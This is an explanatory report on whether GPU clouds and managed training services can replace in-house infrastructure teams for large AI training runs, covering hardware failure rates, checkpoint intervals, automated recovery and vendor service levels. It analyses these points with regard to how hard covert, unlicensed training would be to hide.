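# Managed training platforms and GPU clouds as substitutes for in-house infrastructure teams

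## What a training infrastructure team does

A training infrastructure team builds and runs the computing systems used to train large AI models, while other staff design the models and prepare the data. The team keeps hundreds or thousands of chips working together on one computation, often for weeks. Companies that rent out the chips now sell much of this work as a service, and open-source software does some of it for free.

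Managed training platforms and GPU clouds matter for any law that restricts or licenses the training of powerful AI models. A covert developer, meaning a private group that trains such a model while hiding it from the authorities, has to trust everyone who takes part. If the group can buy or download the expertise to run a training cluster, it could need fewer people of its own. But outsourced work usually goes to a company with its own engineers, billing records and monitoring, so a smaller team does not necessarily make the project easier to hide.

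### The machines and the job

A GPU is a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel, which suits the arithmetic of AI training. Training servers, called nodes, usually hold eight GPUs each, and a cluster is many nodes joined by a fast network called the interconnect. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the South Korean software company Lablup describes a mid-sized cluster it helped to run in 2025. The cluster had 63 nodes, 60 for training and 3 in reserve, with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in total. Within a node, the GPUs exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections at 1.8 terabytes a second. Between nodes, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network from supercomputing, at about 0.1 terabytes a second per GPU, counted the same way. Much of the skill in running a cluster is in keeping traffic off these slower links.

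A training run is one long job on such a cluster. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and every GPU computes its share of the corrections to the model. The GPUs must combine their results before the next step begins, so one dead or slow GPU holds up all the others. A job scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns nodes to jobs and queues the jobs that have to wait. Lablup's own scheduler gives a 60-node run all 60 nodes or none, because a partly filled job would hang at the start while its GPUs sat idle.

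Because failures are inevitable, the run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. The Korean cluster saved one about every two and a quarter hours during the main phase of training, and loading a checkpoint took a median of 31 minutes. The staff who trained the Salamandra models at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had to submit a new job by hand each time an error stopped the run, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), though Slurm also lets users chain jobs so that the next one starts with less human help.

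### The size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A simple rule gives the estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses to process a given piece of text), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) traces the convention to scaling studies of 2020 and 2022 by Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run a token forward through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four for the backward pass, which works out the corrections. The true count varies with the implementation, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*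 (2026) notes.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their parts for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token. It needs as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model, but all 47 billion parameters have to be held in GPU memory.

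*UberWeb* (2026) lists training compute for a range of open models, including a larger example, Trinity Large. This model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold. At an assumed 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, which is reasonable for a well-tuned run on NVIDIA's H100, 1,000 GPUs would need about 38 days.

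### Ways to rent

A vendor here is any outside company that supplies computing, cluster operation or training as a service. GPU clouds are vendors that rent out GPUs. They include large general cloud companies and neoclouds, which are cloud companies whose main business is renting GPUs for AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers of both kinds.

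Customers can buy different amounts of help with running the chips. With bare metal, the customer rents nodes and runs them with little or no help from the vendor. On a managed cluster, the vendor also runs the job scheduler, checks the nodes' health and replaces those that fail. A training API provides the most help. The customer sends data and training instructions, and the vendor runs the cluster out of the customer's sight.

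### Six layers of work

The work divides into six layers, from the physical building to the research. These divisions are for convenience, and one engineer at a small company may cover several.

| Layer | Tasks | Skill needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Find a site; secure electricity and cooling; maintain the hall | Construction, electrical and mechanical engineering | Vendor; own staff only if the developer builds for itself |
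| Hardware installation and testing | Rack and cable the nodes; install firmware and drivers; load-test every GPU and link; swap bad parts | Data-centre technicians, network engineers | Vendor, often with the manufacturer's help; own staff for owned hardware; free test scripts |
| Cluster operation | Set up scheduler, storage and accounts; check node health; replace failed nodes; answer alarms at night | Systems and network administration with GPU experience | Vendor on a managed cluster; own staff on bare metal; free scheduling and monitoring software |
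| Training framework | Split the model and its training over many GPUs; save and load checkpoints; tune speed | Distributed-systems programming | Free software, which own staff configure; vendor behind a training API |
| Watching the run | Follow the model's error, the speed and the hardware; decide when to stop, go back or change settings | Mixed machine-learning and systems experience | Own staff; vendor for the hardware side; free dashboards and restart tools |
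| Model and data research | Choose the design, size and settings; collect, clean and mix data; evaluate the result | Machine-learning research, data engineering | Own staff, with help from published recipes, datasets and free data tools |

Engineers who write about large-scale training often leave out the lower layers of this table. Soumith Chintala's note *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (2024) divides the subject into fitting the model and its data onto the GPUs, moving information between them quickly, and recovering from failures. It omits building, power and installation, presumably because someone else at a large company has already handled them. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the AI company Reka, recalls being "completely taken aback" by how often rented GPUs failed. He could not tell whether Google's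 own chips had failed less often or whether good infrastructure and a dedicated hardware team had shielded him from the failures. A covert developer that recruited experienced researchers from a leading laboratory might still lack the lower layers that others had handled for them.

Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how the AI company took a new cluster from untested machines to training a 70-billion-parameter model in a few months. The cluster had 4,088 H100 GPUs in 511 nodes, according to a short commentary by Stephen Downes. The steps included checking that every machine worked, installing the software, training on a single node and stress-testing the InfiniBand network. Imbue describes its own team as small, but it also thanks four other companies, including NVIDIA and Dell, and five people at the cloud company Voltage Park, without whom it says it could not have done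 the job. Imbue has since released its scripts for free, so other teams can build on them, and calls them a "critical (and often undisclosed)" part of training very large models.

Cluster operation involves the most tasks of any layer. The criteria that Nanos and colleagues sent vendors before testing them cover ten categories. They include a correctly configured scheduler, shared storage that does not drop out at random, and full interconnect speed. They also include automatic checks that take a node out of service when a GPU disappears or a network link falters, heavier weekly tests on idle nodes, and round-the-clock support. These checks catch many faults but do not explain them all. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training runs, reports that 89.9 percent of the failures required a person to read logs in detail to resolve them. The study aimed to automate that reading, so the figure describes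 the skill operators needed before such tools rather than a permanent requirement.

In the Korean cluster, separate companies handled the layers. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. When the run first grew to 60 nodes, starting it took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Tests on two to four nodes had shown no fault, and each layer's records looked normal on their own. The companies found the cause only when they put their readings on one timeline. The 60 nodes were making many small, scattered requests to storage set up for large, orderly ones. Changes on both sides brought the start-up time under eight minutes. Lablup concludes that no single team could have isolated the problem. It sells software for this kind of shared monitoring, which is a reason to discount the general claim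 a little, but its account of the episode is specific and plausible. Such an arrangement would have both a benefit and a risk for a covert developer, because Upstage could leave most of the operating work to the four other firms, but their engineers looked closely at how its training job behaved.

### The OPT-175B logbook

The fullest public diary of this work is the 114-page logbook that Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B in late 2021. Meta meant the 175-billion-parameter model as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and later released the logbook along with it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two months, hardware failures on the 992 GPUs led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 nodes. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad nodes, set those aside and resumed from the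 last checkpoint. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote entries such as "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", and a reminder that idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour.

Other interventions were unrelated to broken machines. Several times the model's error began to rise instead of fall, so the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint where the run still looked numerically healthy and continued with a lower learning rate (the size of each correction to the model). They also tried a different optimisation method mid-run, but changed back when progress stalled. The same people at Meta swapped out nodes and decided when a run had gone wrong and what to do about it. These tasks require different skills, and a managed cluster now does most of the node-swapping.

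The paper credits ten people with training and monitoring the large model, including all five whom it credits with training infrastructure. The acknowledgements thank nine more for removing "infrastructure blockers". The GPUs were rented, and the logbook is full of terms particular to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. The credits include no group for the Microsoft staff who kept the building and the machines running. Ten is therefore a fair figure for the upper layers in 2021, but too low for the whole job. There is also no indication of how much of their time each person gave.

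The framework layer was already partly free. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* names two open-source components for splitting the model over the GPUs, Meta's own and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. *OPT-175B* estimates that the job still ran only 52 to 59 percent of the time. A large cluster does not necessarily need a large staff. Saladi and Bray (2023), two of the nine people in the acknowledgements, described in *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research* how a "small geographically distributed team" had designed, built and operated a Meta cluster of 16,000 GPUs, though that team had support from the rest of Meta.

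### What stays with the developer

Neither rented nor in-house infrastructure includes research judgement or data. Someone has to choose the model's design and size, choose the training data and the proportions of each kind, and recognise a bad result. The provider of a training API runs the cluster, but the customer still has to supply the data and the instructions.

A developer can borrow some of these decisions. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's published settings and assembled their text from existing collections. The team still had to change the settings mid-run and remove many duplicate documents from one of the collections. Data work also requires a lot of engineering. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides for supercomputer users, offers free packages for launching jobs, training and blending data, but still calls data preparation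 "the first wall", a distributed-systems problem that comes before training starts. A covert developer that rented every other layer would still need its own staff for data work, and they would know what they were building.

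## Hardware failures and the work of recovering from them

Hardware failures account for much of the work of operating a cluster. Any one GPU seldom fails, but a whole cluster has failures every few days or even every few hours. A person or a program has to notice each failure, find and replace the faulty machine, and restart the run. On the best-run clusters, software now does this for most failures. A covert developer would still need people to handle the rest.

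### Why one GPU can stop a run

The GPUs in a training run have to combine their results at every step, and models too large for one GPU need further exchanges within the step. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, runs these exchanges, and none can finish until every GPU in the group has contributed.

If one GPU fails, the others usually cannot continue without it. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that communication libraries typically need a full list of members when the job starts and cannot change it midway. The whole job therefore has to stop and restart from its last checkpoint.

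A GPU that is slow but hasn't failed still delays the whole cluster. If 2,047 GPUs finish a step in 10 seconds and one needs 12, every step takes 12 seconds and the cluster loses a sixth of its output.

### How often failures happen

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024 is the usual reference point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. About 78 percent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and GPUs alone caused 58.7 percent. The rate works out as follows:

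16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 2,100 GPU-days per interruption

The average number of days between interruptions is 2,100 divided by the number of GPUs. The figures in the table hold only if the interruption rate per GPU is the same on clusters of every size.

| GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Expected interruptions in 55 days |
|---|---|---|
| 504 | 4.2 days | 13 |
| 2,048 | 25 hours | 53 |
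| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 427 |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 2,600 |

Other papers often quote 2.78 hours for the Llama 3 run, but that figure corresponds to all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

Later data from Meta suggest that the forecast for 100,000 GPUs is only rough. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one per 3,500 GPU-days, a lower rate than Llama 3's. At that rate, a job with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because operators gradually remove bad machines from a cluster they use repeatedly.

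At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster of 504 GPUs would have about 13 interruptions in 55 days. Lablup recorded 17 failure events on the Korean cluster in that time. If the true average were 13, chance alone would produce 17 or more about one time in six. However, the two counts cover different events. Lablup's 17 include five events such as a loss of speed, which need not stop a run, and exclude several kinds of network and software fault that the Llama 3 figure includes. The chips also differ, and the B200 was still new when the Korean run began.

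*From Detection to Recovery* also reports 23 training runs that ended abnormally, or one every 56 hours on average. At the Llama 3 failure rate, there would be one every 100 hours. A developer planning a run of this size should probably expect a stop every two to four days.

### From detection to restart

Failures that leave an error message are the easiest to detect. NVIDIA's driver records a numbered code, called an XID, for many GPU faults, and operators can use the code to choose a remedy. XID 79 means that the GPU has lost its internal connection to the node and the node needs a reboot. XID 94 means a memory error that restarting the job can clear. Of the 21 individual failures that Lablup examined, only 10 had a code that identified the node and the time.

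Without such a code, the job may hang until a timeout ends it, which can take ten minutes to an hour. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which checks for faults every few seconds and detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. Predicting failures is harder. Lablup searched 751 kinds of reading for warning signs and found none that worked across different types of failure, partly because many readings changed only at the moment of the fault.

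The next task is to isolate the faulty machine, which is difficult because all the GPUs stall together. Meta's engineers built a tool that records which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to its end. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused faults, it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. ByteRobust compares what the program is doing on each machine. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point in the code, so machines at a different point are suspects. ByteRobust then removes the suspects' entire group, typically eight machines, even though only one or two are faulty.

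Replacing a failed node is quick if a spare is ready. Salpekar and colleagues found that returning all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting a new set could take five minutes, and that keeping spares on standby removed most of this delay. ByteDance bases the number of spares on its machines' past failure rate, and keeps four for a job on 1,024 machines.

Repairs take longer. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month on its AI clusters, and many of the failures require repair by the vendor. If that rate refers to nodes, a developer that owns 256 nodes would have about 5 to 13 failures a month. It would need spares or a repair contract, whereas a customer on a managed cluster can leave replacement to the provider.

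Restarting a job involves starting its software, reconnecting the GPUs, loading the checkpoint and repeating the work done since the last save. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. Meta's modified version of NCCL connected 16,000 GPUs in 17 seconds and 98,000 in about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

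At the largest sizes, restarting every GPU after each failure becomes unworkable. Meta's engineers calculated that with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, training would advance only 44 percent of the time. They therefore divided a 98,000-GPU run into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that when one group failed, the other 11 could continue after a short pause. They estimated from a single full-scale test that this would raise that share to 80 percent. A covert developer with a few thousand GPUs would not need this method, because at 2,048 GPUs, one 10-minute restart a day takes up less than 1 percent of the time.

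### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but the GPUs may have to pause for each save. Suppose that a save takes δ minutes, that the run saves every T minutes, and that failures come every M minutes on average. Saving then takes up a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work, which costs a fraction T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two costs are equal:

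T = √(2 × δ × M)

Engineers know this as the Young/Daly formula. At the best interval, saving and repeated work together cost a fraction √(2δ/M) of the time.

If each save pauses the run for two minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × M), where M is the mean time between failures in minutes. At 2,048 GPUs, M is about 1,485 minutes, so the best interval is 77 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then each take 2.6 percent of the run's time, for a total of 5.2 percent, or about 75 minutes a day. At 16,384 GPUs, M falls to 186 minutes and the best interval to 27 minutes, and the total loss rises to 14.7 percent, or three and a half hours a day.

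Restart time adds to this loss. If every restart took 31 minutes, the median loading time on the Korean cluster, the extra loss would be 2 percent at 2,048 GPUs and 17 percent at 16,384. Meta's Llama 3 run spent more than 90 percent of elapsed time on useful training, so its saves and restarts must have been much faster than in this example. That measure is similar to goodput, the share of paid GPU time that advances the run, except that it leaves out idle spare nodes.

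The formula assumes that failures arrive at random and at a steady rate, which is only roughly true, but a small team loses little by getting the interval wrong. In the main phase of the Korean run, saves took about 18 seconds and the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes, and by the same formula they lost 2.2 percent of the time instead of 1.3. ByteRobust almost eliminates the pause by copying the checkpoint to the memory of other machines while training continues. In tests it saved after every step and slowed training by less than 1 percent.

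### Slow nodes

Engineers at Amazon use the term "grey nodes" for machines that pass the standard tests but run slowly in real training. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) gives several causes. In one set of readings, a GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, while another at 77°C had slowed to 1.38 gigahertz to avoid overheating. When a network card fails, NCCL may send that GPU's traffic through a neighbour's card without raising an alarm. The standard tests miss such faults because they are short and mainly check that the hardware works, not that it stays fast.

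Amazon's Guard system compares each node with the others in the same job and flags it only when several readings, such as temperature, power draw and network errors, differ from theirs for some time. If the job has not slowed down, Guard keeps the node in and monitors it more closely. If the job has slowed by about 10 percent, Guard waits for the next checkpoint before acting. At 20 percent or more, it restarts the job at once without the node. The suspect node then goes through one to two hours of tests, alone and paired with another node. Guard wrongly flags 12.4 percent of healthy nodes and misses 7.8 percent of slow ones, so the first repairs it tries are mild and easy to reverse.

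With the full system, the average time between failures rose from 6.6 to 16.7 hours, and the time staff spent on an intervention apparently fell from 5.6 hours to half an hour. The paper calls this second measure an "interval", but the fall is an improvement only if the term means working time. A better-run cluster would probably gain less, because this one started from a poor state. Its useful output rose from 5 to 17 percent of the hardware's theoretical maximum, whereas Meta's 98,000-GPU test reached about 45 percent.

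A few bad nodes can cause a large share of job failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes how Meta looked for "lemon" nodes, which failed repeatedly and made up 1.2 percent of one cluster. Removing such nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 to 4 percent.

*From Detection to Recovery* reports a similar concentration. Over 73 days and 224 multi-node sessions, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs. A 60-node job on this cluster always leaves three nodes out, so an exclusion does not prove a defect. But the operators often chose which three to leave out by placing small jobs on suspect nodes to keep the main run off them. For the most-excluded node, these small jobs covered all of its time outside the main run. The operators had no record of each step's speed, so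 they noticed slow nodes only by comparing sessions.

Replacing nodes does not fix every slowdown. In traces from ByteDance's cluster in early 2024, 42.5 percent of jobs ran at least 10 percent slower because of lagging machines, according to *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025). According to Lablup's summary of that study, most of the delay came from unevenly divided work and software pauses, not faulty hardware. Fixing those causes takes someone who understands the training framework.

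### Automatic retries on 504 GPUs

Lablup's software can restart a failed job automatically. On the Korean cluster, it waited about ten minutes and tried again, up to a set number of times. The company identified 12 chains of these retries, of which four (33.3 percent) got training running again. Of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand, 13 (12.5 percent) reached training.

This comparison favours the software, which Lablup sells, because a chain contains several attempts and a manual session only one. A single automatic attempt was no more likely to work than a manual one. Across the 12 chains, four of the 61 retries succeeded, or about 7 percent. Excluding one chain that failed 30 times in a row, the rate is 4 in 31, or 13 percent, almost the same as for manual starts.

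Automatic retries help mainly because they do not depend on anyone being awake. The gap before an automatic retry was nearly always 10 or 11 minutes. The median gap before a manual retry was two minutes, but staff sometimes took more than seven hours. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retry succeeded and 3.3 hours when people restored the run, and the longest manual recovery took 53 hours. However, the 1.9-hour figure comes from only four automatic recoveries, which may have been the easier cases. For a small covert team, the practical benefit would be fewer night shifts.

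Most of the eight failed chains had software or network causes that retries could not fix. In one long outage, staff had replaced some hardware but not renewed the GPU software licences, so the scheduler could not gather 60 nodes. A restart also could not have fixed the storage bottleneck that appeared only at 60 nodes.

### ByteDance's automation at larger scale

ByteRobust automates more of the diagnosis, in a fixed order. If a check points to a particular machine, the system removes it. Otherwise, it stops the job and tests the GPUs and the network. If the machines pass, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the job still fails, it undoes recent changes to the training code. As a last resort, it divides the machines into groups in two different ways and runs a smaller version of the job on each group. The faulty machine is the one in the failing group both times.

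Simple remedies resolved most failures across 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine straight after a check resolved 32.5 percent, trying again resolved 22.7 percent, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2 percent. Only 1.2 percent needed the group test. The order of remedies also allows for mistakes by the developer's own programmers, which better hardware would not prevent.

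Wan and colleagues followed two training jobs on 9,600 GPUs, one lasting three months and the other one month. Productive training accounted for up to 97 percent of elapsed time. The system resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns without human diagnosis by comparing stuck programs. Recovery from an ordinary GPU software error took 93 seconds on average once the system had located the fault, while recovery from invalid numbers in the training took 71 minutes.

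These are the company's own measurements, but they cover long production runs and are more persuasive than Lablup's 12 chains. The system took a lot of engineering time to build. Its main components total about 40,000 lines of code, some of which depend on ByteDance's internal scheduler. A covert developer could not reproduce it without the kind of engineers it hoped to avoid hiring.

### Faults that still need an expert

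Silent data corruption is among the hardest faults to detect. A defective chip returns wrong numbers without an error message or a slowdown, and the exchanges between GPUs spread the error to the whole model. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. Google has estimated that it happens every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

On Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent of the total. Salpekar and colleagues write that automation often handled other types of interruption well, but that these faults often needed manual investigation lasting several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. This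 required knowing how the training framework had spread the model over the machines.

ByteDance had similar difficulties. One case of silent corruption took more than eight hours of testing to trace, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 percent of such faults. In another incident, ByteRobust removed six machines from a hung job as part of its normal routine. Training resumed on other machines long before engineers established, after several days of tests, that two of the six had defective GPUs.

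A smaller developer might never encounter a fault of this kind. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven of roughly 4,000 servers. At that rate, a cluster of 256 nodes would have about a one-in-three chance of containing such a server over a run of similar length. If it did, a team without the right experience would see the model's error jump and not know whether the data, the code or a chip had caused it.

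Most other recovery work is now routine once the tools are in place. Software can save checkpoints, recognise known error codes, swap in a spare node and restart the job. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, but its engineers had already built the tools that made this possible. People still have to set up the automation, solve problems that appear only at full scale, and trace unexplained hangs and bad numbers.

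A covert developer would need this expertise rarely and at unpredictable times. It could employ an engineer who has it or ask a vendor for help, though the vendor's staff might need to examine the job closely. It could also follow ByteDance's example and discard whole groups of suspect machines, which uses more hardware but requires less diagnosis. That works only if the developer can tell which group to discard and has enough spare nodes to replace it.

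## What GPU clouds and managed training services take over

Every GPU cloud takes over the building, the power supply and the physical repair of the machines. How much of the remaining work it does depends on the level of service and the vendor. Two vendors' services with the same description can require very different amounts of work from the customer's own staff.

| Level | What the customer hands over | What the vendor does | What stays with the customer |
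|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Housing, powering and repairing the machines | Installs and tests the nodes and the network; swaps broken parts | Scheduler, storage set-up, health checks and everything above them |
| Managed cluster | Daily operation of the nodes as well | Also runs the scheduler, storage, monitoring and health checks; replaces failed nodes; answers support calls | Training framework, checkpoints, watching the run, research and data |
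| Training API | The whole cluster, the framework and a copy of the training data | Splits the model over the GPUs, recovers from failures, stores the trained weights | Choice of data and method, settings, evaluation |

### Bare metal

On bare metal, the customer's staff have to turn working machines into a cluster and decide when a node needs repair. The vendor then replaces the broken part.

Vendors also use "bare metal" in a narrower sense, for machines with no virtual-machine software between the customer's programs and the hardware. A managed cluster can be bare metal in this sense, as with CoreWeave's managed service. Nebius gives its customers virtual machines instead, but these matched the speed of bare metal in the tests for ClusterMAX 2.0 by Nanos and colleagues.

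Frontier AI laboratories often choose to run the machines themselves. They rent bare-metal servers and generally give the vendor's operators only read-only access, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). One reason is that many neoclouds isolate their customers from one another poorly. A covert developer might also want to limit its vendor's access, but it would then have to hire the people whom a managed service replaces.

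### Testing before hand-over

At any level of service, the vendor should test new machines before a customer gets them. Testing takes the most work for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network. Nanos and colleagues describe how a provider brings such a rack into service when it is new or after repairing its rear cabling.

Technicians check that the connectors line up, turn on the power and install matching firmware on every component. They adjust the electrical signals until all 72 GPUs can reach one another at full speed. If a link fails at this point, they may have to start again. They then install an operating system and drivers that match the firmware, and connect the rack to the wider network. Finally, they run the processors and the network at full load together, so that all the parts heat up and expand as they would in real training. Providers say the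 whole process takes from nine hours to several days.

According to SemiAnalysis, Nebius tests its machines at the factory, at installation, with its virtual-machine software in place, and finally as a complete cluster. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* reports the vendor's own figure of 56.6 hours of stable operation for one customer on 3,000 GPUs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of that size would stop every 17 hours on average. The Nebius figure is very good if it is also an average, but means much less if it is a single unbroken stretch. With random failures at the Llama 3 rate, a month would contain about 43 gaps between failures, and about one gap in 29 would last that long.

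The customer still needs someone who can check that the cluster works. Users have told Nanos and colleagues about "giving back" clusters that turned out not to work properly. Most of the tests are free programs, such as one that measures how fast GPUs exchange data and one that trains a small model across several nodes, but the person checking must know what speeds to expect and what a low speed implies.

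### One failed node on a managed cluster

Managed clusters suit customers who have money but little experience operating machines. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) half-jokingly describe their ideal reader as a founder who may have billions of dollars to spend on computing but has no opinion on operating-system versions and has never managed a fleet of machines.

CoreWeave calls its managed service SUNK, for Slurm on Kubernetes. Kubernetes manages the machines and the software on them, while Slurm queues the training jobs. Nanos and colleagues explain how the two work together when a node fails.

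When a training job ends, for example because a GPU failure crashed it, Slurm runs a short script called an epilog that checks the health of the nodes. If the script finds a fault, it reports an error to Slurm's controller, which puts the node into a "drain" state and gives it no further jobs. Another program copies this information between Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm also schedules any Kubernetes jobs on the cluster, so they stay off the faulty node too. The epilog cannot catch a fault while a job is hung, so a good provider also checks the nodes in the background.

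The next step is to find a replacement. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that the best providers with clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs say they keep 2 to 6 percent of their nodes in reserve. At that rate, a customer with 256 nodes would have 5 to 15 spares that it did not have to manage. CoreWeave and Oracle have also begun to guarantee that each GB200 rack will work 99 percent of the time, and to pay penalties if it does not. That still allows about seven hours of downtime a month per rack.

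Once a healthy node is in place, the job can restart from its last checkpoint, provided the customer's training code has saved one and can load it.

Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, a managed service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), goes through similar steps. When Nanos and colleagues simulated hardware failures, HyperPod identified them in under two minutes and had healthy nodes in the cluster in under 20 minutes. AWS says that restarting from a checkpoint takes 15 minutes and that its "checkpointless" training recovers in 1 minute 45 seconds. This method keeps a copy of each GPU's part of the model in another GPU's memory, so a replacement node can copy it directly instead of loading it from storage. Nanos and colleagues confirmed the shorter time, but only for a simple job on four nodes. Amazon developed the method for its own Nova models and has used it on more than 1,000 GPUs.

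The extra copies take up GPU memory, which can slow training. In their cost model, Nanos and colleagues assume a loss of 5 percent. For a covert developer with 2,048 GPUs, the slowdown would probably outweigh the time saved. At the Llama 3 failure rate, such a cluster stops about once every 25 hours, so saving 13 minutes on each restart gains less than 1 percent of the run. The method also avoids repeating work done since the last checkpoint, but with quick saves this gains only about another 2 percent. The method becomes worthwhile on much larger clusters. It works only on AWS, with Kubernetes and one family of NVIDIA training software.

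Customers of CoreWeave and AWS still need someone who understands the training program. Nanos and colleagues conclude that users with more than 1,000 GPUs have to handle some failures themselves and design their code for the cluster it runs on.

### Storage, network tuning and support engineers

A large run needs fast storage for the data and checkpoints in use, and cheaper storage for everything else. Nanos and colleagues assume 500 terabytes of fast storage and 10 petabytes of cheap storage for a pretraining cluster of 5,184 GPUs. The vendor runs the storage, but the customer may have to choose its speed. One AWS file system comes in four speeds, and AWS charges about three times as much for four times the speed. Slow storage makes every restart longer. It can also cause problems that small tests don't reveal, as the Korean cluster's operators found when they first used all 60 nodes.

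Network tuning can take more of the customer's time on a large general cloud than on a good neocloud. AWS uses its own network, EFA, where many other clouds use InfiniBand. AWS users reported that several engineers could spend weeks or months getting NVIDIA's NCCL library to run as fast over EFA as on other networks. They had to work through four or five layers of software and hardware to trace a fault. On clusters from providers with a Gold rating, the network ran at the expected speed with little or no set-up.

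For a very large training job on one of the general clouds, Nanos and colleagues assume a month of paid testing and tuning at the start, then two engineers working one week in every month, which is about half of one full-time job in total. The engineers' salaries are small compared with the rent for 5,184 GPUs, but a covert developer would need people who have this skill and whom it can trust.

Vendors' support engineers can supply some of the skill instead. Gold-rated providers let customers talk directly to engineers at any hour, at no extra charge. Silver-rated providers, one level down, usually include support in the price, but few offer direct contact with engineers around the clock. AWS charges separately for support, starting at 10 percent of the bill and falling to 3 percent for the largest customers.

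A vendor's support can matter more than the initial state of its cluster. Core42, a cloud company from the United Arab Emirates, gave Nanos and colleagues a cluster with unusual network cards, and the testers had to rebuild their software to use them. Core42's engineers helped throughout and even corrected the testers' mistakes with Slurm. At Fluidstack, SemiAnalysis found so many health checks in the start-up script that a session on a single node took over a minute to begin, but the company's staff dealt with each problem quickly and precisely. Help like this could let a small team get by with much less expertise, though the vendor's engineers would often have to look at the team's job to fix it.

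### What downtime costs

Nanos and colleagues also estimate how much the quality of a vendor is worth in money. They distinguish between a "hot" spare, which is ready to join the job at once, and a "cold" one, for which the job has to wait. With a cold spare, each failure costs:

(t_find + T/2 + t_start + t_replace) × GPUs in the job × price per GPU-hour

Here t_find is the time to identify the failure, T is the interval between checkpoints, t_start is the time to restart the job, and t_replace is the time to repair or replace the node. With a hot spare, the job can restart without waiting for the failed node to be repaired or replaced, so t_replace adds almost nothing to the lost time.

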